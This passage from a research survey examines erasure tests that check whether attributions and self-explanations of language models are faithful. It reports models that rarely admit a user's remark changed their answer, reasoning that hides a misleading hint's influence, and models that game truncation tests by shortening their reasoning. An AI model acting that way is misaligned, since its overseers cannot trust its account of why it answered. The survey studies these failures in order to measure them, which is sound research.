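| Unknown-word token | 0.6 | 97.5 |

For the general model, the editors produced far more natural text than the usual operators. The low numbers for the version trained on one task are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think such training makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. They also cite evidence that it weakens a model's knowledge of ordinary language, so this version might just be worse at recognising strange text.

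With the smallest editor, the best gradient method needed to mask 33.4% of the tokens to change the review-trained model's predictions, and random choice needed 44.6%. Integrated gradients needed 45.7%, but this version averaged only five gradients, whereas Madsen and colleagues used 50. For the general model, the best method needed 40.8% and random choice 44.8%. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for the general model. The 50% limit makes all these differences look smaller, because the hardest texts would need more changes than it allows.

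Like any substitute word, the editor's replacements add evidence of their own, and the editor chooses them to favour another class. Suppose an attribution selects "film" in the earlier invented review, "A funny film with a superb cast and a decent script", and the editor replaces it with "disaster". If the prediction changes, this shows only that a negative word in that position can outweigh the rest, not that "film" was evidence for the original prediction.

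The editor can also introduce a new opinion easily by replacing a noun or adjective, but hardly at all by replacing "the". An attribution that favoured content words could therefore beat random choice without reflecting how the classifier reached its prediction. Comparing the attribution with a random choice of content words would be a stricter check. Replacing erased passages with ones retrieved from other texts would also introduce new content.

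The score also depends on the editor's skill. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five ways of rewriting texts to change a BERT classifier's output. Large language models wrote the most natural versions but often failed to change the prediction, while established methods that replaced words using the classifier's internal information were better at changing it. A failed edit may therefore be due to a weak editor rather than a poor attribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the attribution methods ranked similarly with each of their three editors, which is reassuring, but the editors had all learned from the same kind of examples. The researchers also warn that an editor might change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

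### Erasing part of a word

Soft erasure weakens words instead of removing them completely. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras set a random selection of the numbers in each token's vector to zero. The token's attribution score, a, determines how many survive:

- For soft comprehensiveness, each number survives with probability 1 − a.
- For soft sufficiency, each number survives with probability a.

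If "lacks" has a score of 0.6 and a vector of 768 numbers, the first test keeps about 307 of them and the second keeps about 461. Each token's score determines how much of it is erased, so the tester does not have to choose a rationale length. These tests can also distinguish two attributions that select the same top words but give them different scores, which comprehensiveness at a single cut-off cannot do.

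Zhao and Aletras measured how often each test gave a real attribution a better score than a random one, a quantity called diagnosticity. It was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, it was 0.462 and 0.349. The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 0.5 expected from choosing between the two attributions at random. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because these versions of the scores replace negative changes with zero, and a tie does not count as a success.

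It is also unclear whether partly erased vectors are familiar to a model. Zhao and Aletras compare their method to dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero. But dropout rates are often low, such as the 10% in Pham and colleagues' classifiers, while soft erasure can remove most of a vector.

A later version for generative models keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector, with a probability set by the token's score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors methods that give higher scores overall. The expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of their scores, so a method with higher scores preserves more of the text. The table shows the results on long film reviews for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama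 3.1.

| Attribution method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table, apparently because they kept several times as many words. The same concern applies to Zhao and Aletras's version, where higher scores preserve more of each vector.

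Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same share π of the words:

(1/N) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but the first would keep 1.16 words on average and the second 1.8. For a target of 45%, the first method needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each score, and the second needs α = 1. Their scores are then the same, so the test treats them equally. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of the target π between 5% and 95% and calculate the area under the curve.

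After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another generative model. On comprehensiveness, they still beat at least two real methods on each model. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness, but it had an advantage because Huang and Chan had relied on these same scores to choose how many of the model's layers it used.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need more context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top words badly. Unfamiliar input could also be a cause, since they acknowledge that texts with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural ones. Controlling the amount of erasure makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't make the altered text more familiar to the model.

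### What each repair costs and assumes

| Repair | Main cost | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive ROAR | 45 training runs per attribution method and dataset, with nine levels and five seeds | The retrained models reason like the original |
| F-Fidelity | One extra round of training, shared by all methods | The stand-in relies on the same words as the original |
| Masked fine-tuning | About twice as many passes through the training data, and a model with a mask token | The model reasons about masked and complete texts in the same way |
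| Averaging over likely substitutes | Around ten runs of the classifier for each word, plus BERT | What a word adds to its context reflects how much the classifier relies on it |
| Counterfactual editor | Training an editor, then up to five edits per text | The places where an edit changes the prediction are where the original evidence was |
| Soft erasure with a fixed share kept | 285 runs per score for each prediction, with 15 random samples at 19 levels | The model treats zeroed vectors as missing information |

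## What changes when the model generates text or explains itself?

A classifier makes one prediction for each text, so a tester can measure how erasing words changes the probability of a single class. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The tester has to decide which part of the answer to score, which of the model's words to leave in place, and whether to let the model write a new answer after the erasure.

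Generative models can also write self-explanations. A tester can check one by erasing whatever it names, which may be a few words, a whole document or a step in the model's written reasoning.

### Rescoring the answer or generating a new one

The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T to a prompt x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

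*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table gives invented probabilities for this translation, treating each French word as one token.

| Prompt | "Le" | "chien" | "est" | "noir" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.867 |
| Without "black" | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
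| Without "dog" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.015 |

If the tester scores only "noir", erasing "black" has a large effect and erasing "dog" has almost none. If the tester scores the whole answer, erasing "dog" has a slightly larger effect than erasing "black".

Both tests rescore the original answer by measuring how probable the same French words are under the altered prompt. This shows how strongly the prompt supports the answer the model gave. Regeneration instead lets the model write a new answer, to show what it would have written from the altered prompt. Without "black", it might choose another colour or ask for the missing word. Nguyen recommends rescoring when the aim is to explain a whole answer, and treats regeneration as a test of a different claim.

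Rescoring gives exact probabilities, but it makes the model continue from words it might not have written under the altered prompt. Regeneration avoids this problem, but the tester then has to decide whether two differently worded answers count as the same. Regeneration is often the only option. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that most of the best-performing models are available only through closed interfaces, and that methods that need a model's internal scores do not work when the interface returns only text.

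The two approaches can disagree sharply when the model writes out its working. Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 3 red pens and 2 blue pens, and the model answers "3 + 2 = 5, so there are 5 pens". The tester erases "3" from the prompt and rescores only the final "5". The score probably stays high, because "3 + 2 = 5" still appears earlier in the answer. Rescoring the whole answer would show a drop, because the "3" at the start of the sum is now hard to predict. A regenerated answer would probably be different too.

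Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence. Their method, CAGE, divides the influence on each generated token among all the tokens before it, in shares that add up to one, and then traces the shares back to the prompt. If the final "5" gets 0.1 of its influence directly from the "3" in the prompt and 0.6 from the earlier "5", which gets 0.4 of its own from that "3", the total influence of the "3" is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34. Methods that count only direct influence would give 0.1. On four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, CAGE improved attributions by up to 40% on average. The calculation assumes that influence multiplies along each path. It also sets negative influences to zero, so it does not describe a token that makes another less likely.

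### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that an attribution for a generative model has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question it answers. The Attribution Contract lists five things to specify: the score, what stays fixed, the output being explained, the process that generates it, and the tokens that can receive credit. In the translation example, an attribution could answer at least three such questions.

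| Question | Output explained | Tokens that can receive credit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict "noir"? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| Which prompt words account for "noir"? | "noir" | The prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words account for the translation? | The whole answer | The prompt | The whole answer |

For the question in the top row, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. For the question in the middle row, most goes to "black". An erasure test has to match the question, so the tester erases only tokens that can receive credit and measures the change in the specified score.

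Nguyen measured how much the choice matters by applying integrated gradients to a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own generated tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt, and the rest to formatting tokens.

Someone who took this as an account of the prompt's influence might conclude that the question mattered less than the model's own words. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer who finds a false statement in a summary might see that most of the credit goes to the summary's preceding words and decide that the source document did not cause the error, even though the document may have led the model to write those words.

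Leaving the generated tokens out of the results afterwards does not solve the problem. When Nguyen held them fixed and recalculated the attribution for the prompt alone, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. The ranking also depended on the choice of score. Attributions for a token's raw score and for its probability had a rank correlation of only 0.62, so a tester who explains one and measures the fall in the other is testing the explanation against a quantity it was not meant to explain.

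These figures come from one attribution method and very short answers, and the shares could be quite different for an essay. The attributions did contain useful information about the model. When every earlier token could receive credit, erasing tokens in ranked order did better than erasing them in random order for 91% of generated tokens.

### Erasing the words a model cites

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, developed an erasure test that needs only the model's written replies:

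1. The model classifies a text.
2. The tester asks it to list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the class.
3. The tester replaces each listed word with a marker that reads "REDACTED".
4. In a new conversation, the model classifies the altered text and may answer "unknown".

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text, so a switch from "positive" to "negative" is not enough. The test uses a new conversation because the model might otherwise change its answer to fit the explanation it has just given.

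The results varied with the model and the task. The words that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 listed usually passed the check when the model judged whether one text follows from another or answered simple questions about where people are, but not when it classified film reviews. The much smaller Mistral 7B did well on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly, so their results don't cover explanations of mistakes. They also consider a failed check less informative than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

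Many later studies count any change in the prediction as a pass, and some ask for a fixed number of words, so that a model cannot pass by listing half the text. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, for the single most important word. They then trained the models to name the word whose removal lowered their confidence the most. The table shows how often redacting the named word changed the prediction.

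| Task | 7B, before (%) | 7B, after (%) | 13B, before (%) | 13B, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| News topics | 24.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |

The scores before training look very low partly because 100% was unattainable. On a sample of the short posts, redacting the word with the largest effect on the 7B model's confidence changed only 34% of its predictions. With two classes, redacting any other single word could not have changed more, so every possible one-word explanation would have failed for most of these posts.

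Training the models on the correct labels for the tasks mostly did not help, which suggests that the gains came from learning about their own predictions. But the training used the same kind of erasure as the test, so the models may have learned which words tend to pass that test. Doi and colleagues also found that models that had learned to name a word became better at a different form of explanation, editing a text to change their own prediction.

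Tests of a model's own explanations need a random baseline as much as tests of attributions do. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to classify sentence pairs and then asked it which words mattered. Masking the words it named changed 22% of its predictions, compared with 28% for random words and 46% for words chosen by a gradient method. Part of the gap may come from poor instruction-following, because a model that lists too few words, or words not in the text, leaves fewer words to mask.

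The language of the explanation can also affect the result. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify a text, quote the evidence word for word, and explain the decision in either the text's language or English. For Hindi sentence pairs, masking the evidence quoted by Qwen2.5-7B changed 72% of its predictions when it explained itself in Hindi and 46% when it did so in English. Keeping only the quoted evidence preserved 25% of the predictions with Hindi explanations and 39% with English ones.

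The model's accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so reading comprehension apparently doesn't explain the difference. Shorter quotations probably don't either, because they should have made the predictions harder to preserve. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the English instruction led the model to quote evidence that would justify the label, rather than the evidence its prediction had depended on.

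In some tests, the model is asked to edit the text rather than list words. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to change a text just enough to reverse their own prediction. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When asked to name the key words before editing, the models made edits that agreed better with human annotations but were less likely to change the prediction.

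Like the counterfactual editor described earlier, a model that edits its own input adds new evidence, so it could succeed without identifying what it had relied on in the original text. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that a model's text may contain patterns that the same model recognises.

### Removing a source the model says it used

Many users mainly want to know whether an answer depended on a document, a search result or their own suggestion. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the whole source. Each prompt ended with an instruction to add a line naming any supplied information that the answer relied on, or "none". In the main experiment, the source was a user's remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure."

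They then ran the model four times without the remark. If the model had answered X with the remark present but gave X at most once in the four reruns, they counted the remark as influential. If it gave X at least three times, or had not answered X with the remark present, they counted the remark as not influential. They left out the remaining cases, in which the model gave X in exactly two reruns.

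The table shows results on 1,708 questions for five of the eleven frontier models they tested and for a small open model they trained. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model credits an influential remark and how often it leaves out one that was not influential. Always crediting the user, never crediting them, and guessing at random all score 0.50.

| Model | Influential remarks credited | Other remarks credited | Balanced accuracy |
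|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Most of the frontier models' explanations rarely mentioned that a remark had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini's explanations usually attributed the answer to the user, whether or not the remark had changed it. Such remarks seldom changed the strongest models' answers (only 126 cases for Claude Opus 5.5), but when they did, the user would usually not have found out.

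Zhou and colleagues trained the model on its own reasoning and answers, correcting only the final line using the results of the reruns. Before training, Qwen3-8B had credited 6% of influential remarks. When they instead trained it to acknowledge the remark in its reasoning, the reasoning became fairly accurate (0.74 in a smaller test), but the final line stayed at 0.50. A model's reasoning and its final line can therefore differ on whether a remark had an influence, so testers have to specify which one they are testing.

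The effect of training also depended on which sources it included. A version trained only on user remarks became worse at reporting its use of search results, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of source improved reporting for some new kinds but barely changed it for notes in the system prompt.

### Cutting or corrupting written reasoning

Many models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning looks like an explanation, but it is also part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. A tester can therefore erase part of the reasoning and leave the prompt unchanged.

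Lanham and colleagues introduced the best-known tests of this kind in 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers tested Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. The table lists four common tests, with details from a later version in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026).

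| Test | What the tester removes or replaces | Sign that the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Part of the reasoning, such as one third | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Every character, replaced with dots | The answer changes |
| Added mistakes | A correct step, replaced with a wrong one | The answer follows the mistake |
| Paraphrasing | The wording, but not the meaning | The answer stays the same |

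Early answering resembles a comprehensiveness test, except that the prompt remains complete. In the pen example, a tester could delete "3 + 2 = 5" and the model could still add the numbers in the question. An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the written sum, but the model may still have used the sum when it was there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. A tester can check for this constraint by inserting an error.

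*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting off the end of the reasoning changed fewer answers than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied. The difference was especially clear in small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These models might have finished the calculation internally, or the earlier steps might already have made the answer obvious.

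When a tester corrupts a step in the middle of a reasoning chain, the later steps can still reveal the correct result. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by deleting everything after the corrupted step, and repeats the test at up to five positions in each chain. The altered chain then differs from the original in both content and length, so the test combines adding a mistake with early answering.

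Passing these tests does not prove that the reasoning is a complete account. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Some of the hint's influence goes straight from the prompt to the answer, so changing the written steps cannot reveal its source. Test scores can also improve for reasons other than faithfulness. In *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for doing well on two truncation tests cut their reasoning to about 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for models rewarded only for correct answers.

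### Do generative models break the three assumptions?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for self-explanations, because large language models violate all three of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Theirs is an opinion paper that relies on other people's experiments. They make one objection for each assumption:

- **Model assumption:** a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.
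- **Prediction assumption:** small changes in a prompt can alter the answer, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar for the model.
- **Linearity assumption:** a model can ignore the input and answer from what it already knows, or refuse to answer because the altered input looks strange.

### Variation between runs

Random variation can spoil a test that compares single runs. Suppose a model labels a review positive in 90% of runs, and erasing a certain word doesn't change that rate. A tester who runs the model once with the word and once without it will still see different labels 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and in those cases the word will seem to matter although it has no effect.

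Repeated sampling solves most of this problem. The tester runs the model many times on each version of the text and compares how often each answer appears. Running the model twice on the unaltered text gives a baseline for how often its answers differ by chance. If token probabilities are available, the tester can avoid random word choice by rescoring the original answer, though some hosted models may still give slightly different results each time.

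A few runs may not be enough if the model's answer varies between runs. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without the user's remark, the four reruns that Zhou and colleagues use will contain that answer at most once in 31% of cases and at least three times in another 31%, so whether the remark counts as influential depends largely on chance. If the model would give the suggested answer only 10% of the time, the reruns will contain it at most once in 95% of cases.

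The objection from randomness therefore calls for a more careful version of the model assumption, in which two models match if they give the same answers with the same frequencies, but it does not invalidate erasure tests. But repeated sampling describes the model's usual behaviour, while a self-explanation is meant to describe one particular run. If a model reaches "positive" by two routes in different runs, an average over the runs cannot show which route produced the answer the user received.

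### Fragile prompts

As the earlier section on erased texts showed, extra spaces alone can change a model's answer, which supports the concern about fragile prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity separately, and some studies of self-explanations have done so. Madsen and colleagues varied the wording of their instructions to the largest Llama 2 model and found little difference in how often its explanations passed. Banerjee and colleagues asked for the explanation before the evidence instead of after it and saw the same overall pattern.

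These checks show that the average results were stable, but individual predictions could still have changed in both directions. They also varied the instructions, not the damage erasure does to the text. Testers can check for that damage with a random baseline, redacting uncited words of a similar type to the cited ones.

Asking a model for an explanation changes the prompt, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that this can affect the prediction. The model may then explain a different prediction from the one it would have made without the request. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by asking for the explanation only after the model has answered.

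### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer after erasure may be responding to the missing evidence, which supports the explanation, or to the strange text. The "unknown" option in the redaction test gives the model a normal answer for missing evidence, but the model might also choose it because the text is full of redaction markers. The comparison with words that the model did not cite can help separate these causes too.

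The score can change a lot depending on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a test counts any change of label as a pass, and 100 erasures lead to 20 different labels, 30 refusals and 50 unchanged labels. The pass rate is 50% if refusals count as changes, 20% if they count as failures, and 29% if the tester leaves them out. Researchers need to report refusals separately so that readers can calculate all three figures.

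### When an answer survives erasure

An unchanged answer can mean that the explanation was wrong, but it can also reflect a model's bias towards certain labels. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input to Llama 2 and Mistral, which they had not yet trained on the tasks, fewer than 2% of the labels changed on sentence pairs and on fact-checking. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study in support of their third objection, but Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the result to this bias rather than to stored knowledge. On the sentence pairs, Llama 2 answered "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, for more than 80% of the examples.

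If a model gives the same label almost regardless of the text, an explanation that attributes the label to particular words is probably unfaithful, and the erasure test correctly rejects it. After the models were trained on the sentence pairs, masking every word changed 57% to 81% of the labels, depending on the model. Even if a model's labels depended closely on the text, this figure would not reach 100%, because the model must still give some label to a fully masked input, and texts that already had that label will keep it.

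An unchanged answer can also mean that the model had another way to reach it, as in the earlier example of the famous film. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and supplies a passage that says it is Canberra. Two models answer "Canberra" and say they relied on the passage. One copies the answer from a passage when there is one and otherwise answers from memory. The other ignores passages and always answers from memory.

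| Passage | Model that copies from passages | Model that ignores passages |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Canberra" | Canberra | Canberra |
| Removed | Canberra, from memory | Canberra |
| Changed to say "Sydney" | Sydney | Canberra |

Removing the passage gives the same result for both models, even though the explanation is true of only one. The model's memory acts like a redundant word that the tester cannot erase. This violates the prediction assumption as much as the linearity assumption, because the copying model processes the prompt without the passage differently from the original prompt.

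Changing the passage to say "Sydney" distinguishes these two models, but the test can miss other models that use passages. A model that uses passages only when they agree with its memory would answer "Canberra" in all three rows, even if the passage had contributed to its original answer. An answer that changes to match the altered passage is therefore good evidence that the model uses passages, but an unchanged answer does not show whether it does.

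The same uncertainty affects half of the self-attribution results. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a source can reinforce an answer without changing it, so a model may have used a source labeled "not influential". If the copying model correctly said that it had relied on the passage, their test would count this as a false attribution. Some of the non-influential remarks that GPT-5.5 credited may be similar cases. The low rates of crediting influential remarks are more secure, because removing those remarks mostly made the suggested answer disappear.

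Testers can reduce the problem by asking questions the model cannot answer from memory, such as questions about invented people or private documents. They can also use passages that argue for a wrong answer, as Zhou and colleagues did in one experiment. If the model gives that wrong answer with the passage and almost never without it, the answer probably did not come from stored knowledge.

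## Do the scores separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones?

Ideally, researchers would check an erasure score by testing whether it gives a better score to an explanation known to be faithful than to one known to be unfaithful. They don't have such pairs for an ordinary trained model because nobody knows how it reached its output. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* calls this a paradox, since testing a measure of faithfulness seems to require one that is already accepted.

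Researchers avoid the problem by comparing real explanations with random ones, which have no connection to the model, or by building models that must rely on reasons the researchers chose.

### Real attributions against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang, who wrote that study, define the diagnosticity of a measure as a probability:

diagnosticity = P(the measure rates u as more faithful than v | u is more faithful than v)

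For each text, they took u from an attribution method chosen at random from LIME, leave-one-out and several versions of the gradient and integrated gradients. For v, they gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network (an older design that reads short runs of words).

| Measure | BERT (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Model runs per explanation |
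|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation with single erasures | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens erased before a flip | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| One-token flip | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Monotonicity checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily as the tester restores tokens from least to most important. The correlation measure compares each token's score with the effect of erasing that token alone. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best on average and needed few runs, so Chan and colleagues recommend them.

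The one-token test scores far worse than guessing mostly because ties count as failures. Suppose erasing the top token flips the prediction for 10% of real attributions and 2% of random ones, independently of each other. The real attribution then scores higher in 9.8% of the pairs and lower in 1.8%, and the rest are ties. Diagnosticity is therefore 0.098, even though the test is right in about 84% of the pairs that aren't tied.

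The 77% figure for comprehensiveness assumes that the real attributions are more faithful than the random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with probability above 1 − ε, their estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity. With ε = 0.1, the true value would be between 67% and 87%. They expect ε to be small because real methods use information from the model, but they did not measure ε.

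Rating real attributions above random ones is also an easy test. Real attributions for a film review often rank sentiment adjectives highly, so a measure that just counts those adjectives among an attribution's top words could have high diagnosticity without running the model or measuring faithfulness. A measure that fails this test is not much use, but passing it doesn't show that a measure can tell which of two reasonable attributions is more faithful.

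### Win rates and the choice of operator

A tester can also use random tokens to judge a single explanation. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty keep only the rationale and calculate how much of the model's original confidence survives:

retained signal = (rationale only − empty text) / (full text − empty text)

They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats.

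In one example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The attention weights select "gorgeous" and "seductive". The tester can delete the other words or use infill, which replaces them with words from other texts, excluding any that indicate a label.

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
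| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retained signal | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

The retained signal halves even though the review, the model and the rationale are the same. Basu and Chakraborty count win rates above 60% as faithful, so both results pass, although they label the second only "weakly faithful" in their table.

Even a 92% win rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Their formula for the p-value, the probability that a random set would do this well, is (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51. This gives about 0.10 for 4 such sets and 0.33 for the 16 under infill. A five-word review also has only ten possible pairs of words, so about five of the 50 random sets would be the rationale itself. Win rates are more informative when averaged over many texts.

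Basu and Chakraborty did this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks with 500 texts each. They treat a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence. For attention weights, changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 results across that threshold:

| Model | Task | Deletion (%) | Infill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
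| Llama 3.1 8B | Long film reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-2 | Short film reviews | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Short film reviews | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| LFM2 2.6B | News topics | 57.0 | 51.1 |

Three of these changes are under ten points and matter only because the scores are near the threshold. The other two are much larger. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same explanations are far better than random under one operator and somewhat worse than random under the other. The remaining 23 results stayed on the same side of the threshold, and some hardly changed. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, scored 77.3% on sentence pairs under one operator and 77.5% under the other.

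Infill often gave higher win rates than deletion on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text leaves a badly damaged fragment. Infill keeps the length, but the resulting string of unrelated words is not natural text either. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as uncertainty.

Under deletion, 18 of 56 results were below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than random tokens. Fourteen came from gradients and four from attention. Nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50%. Some of these nine may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals the study gives for other results extend up to 5.5 points each way. Others are clearly worse than random, such as 29.5% for gradients with GPT-2 on sentence pairs. These results cast some doubt on the assumption behind diagnosticity, that real attributions are almost always more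 faithful than random ones.

To check their method, Basu and Chakraborty examined four reviews where the gradient method had picked words such as "a" over the sentiment adjectives. The win rate was 0% with both operators. The check assumes the model did not rely on "a", which is the kind of plausibility judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. A stronger check needs a model whose basis for its predictions is known.

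Random baselines did show why raw scores can mislead. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps, rather than tokens, from the written reasoning of ten large models. They counted a raw score above 0.5 or a win rate against random removal above 55% as a positive verdict. The two verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the raw score, comprehensiveness, was 0.95, but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost any steps damaged the answer, and removing random steps usually damaged it more than removing the selected ones.

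### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to use a reason that they had planted in the data:

1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1", and a rule that connects them to the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens and set each label by the rule. Adding these copies makes the training data 20% larger.
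3. Train one model on the enlarged data and a comparison model on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the planted tokens.
5. Check whether an attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

In the simplest rule, one special token determines the label. In another, that token counts only if a second special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two special tokens. The data for the two-token rules also include some ordinary texts with a single special token added and the label unchanged, so that one token alone does not reliably predict the label.

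The models with planted shortcuts scored at least 99.7% on the test texts, and the comparison models scored 50%. The other words in these texts therefore could not indicate the label, so the successful models must have used the planted tokens.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in short film reviews. The gradient for a token is a vector with one number for each number in the token's own vector. "Size" is the magnitude of the gradient vector, and "mean" is the average of its numbers.

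| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | BERT, order | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

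The size of the gradient identified the planted tokens almost perfectly for BERT but found only about half of those in the LSTM's two-token rules. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. With BERT, averaging the gradient instead of taking its size missed most of the planted tokens. Chan and colleagues included this averaged version among their "relatively faithful" attributions, so in some of their pairs, neither attribution may have been clearly more faithful.

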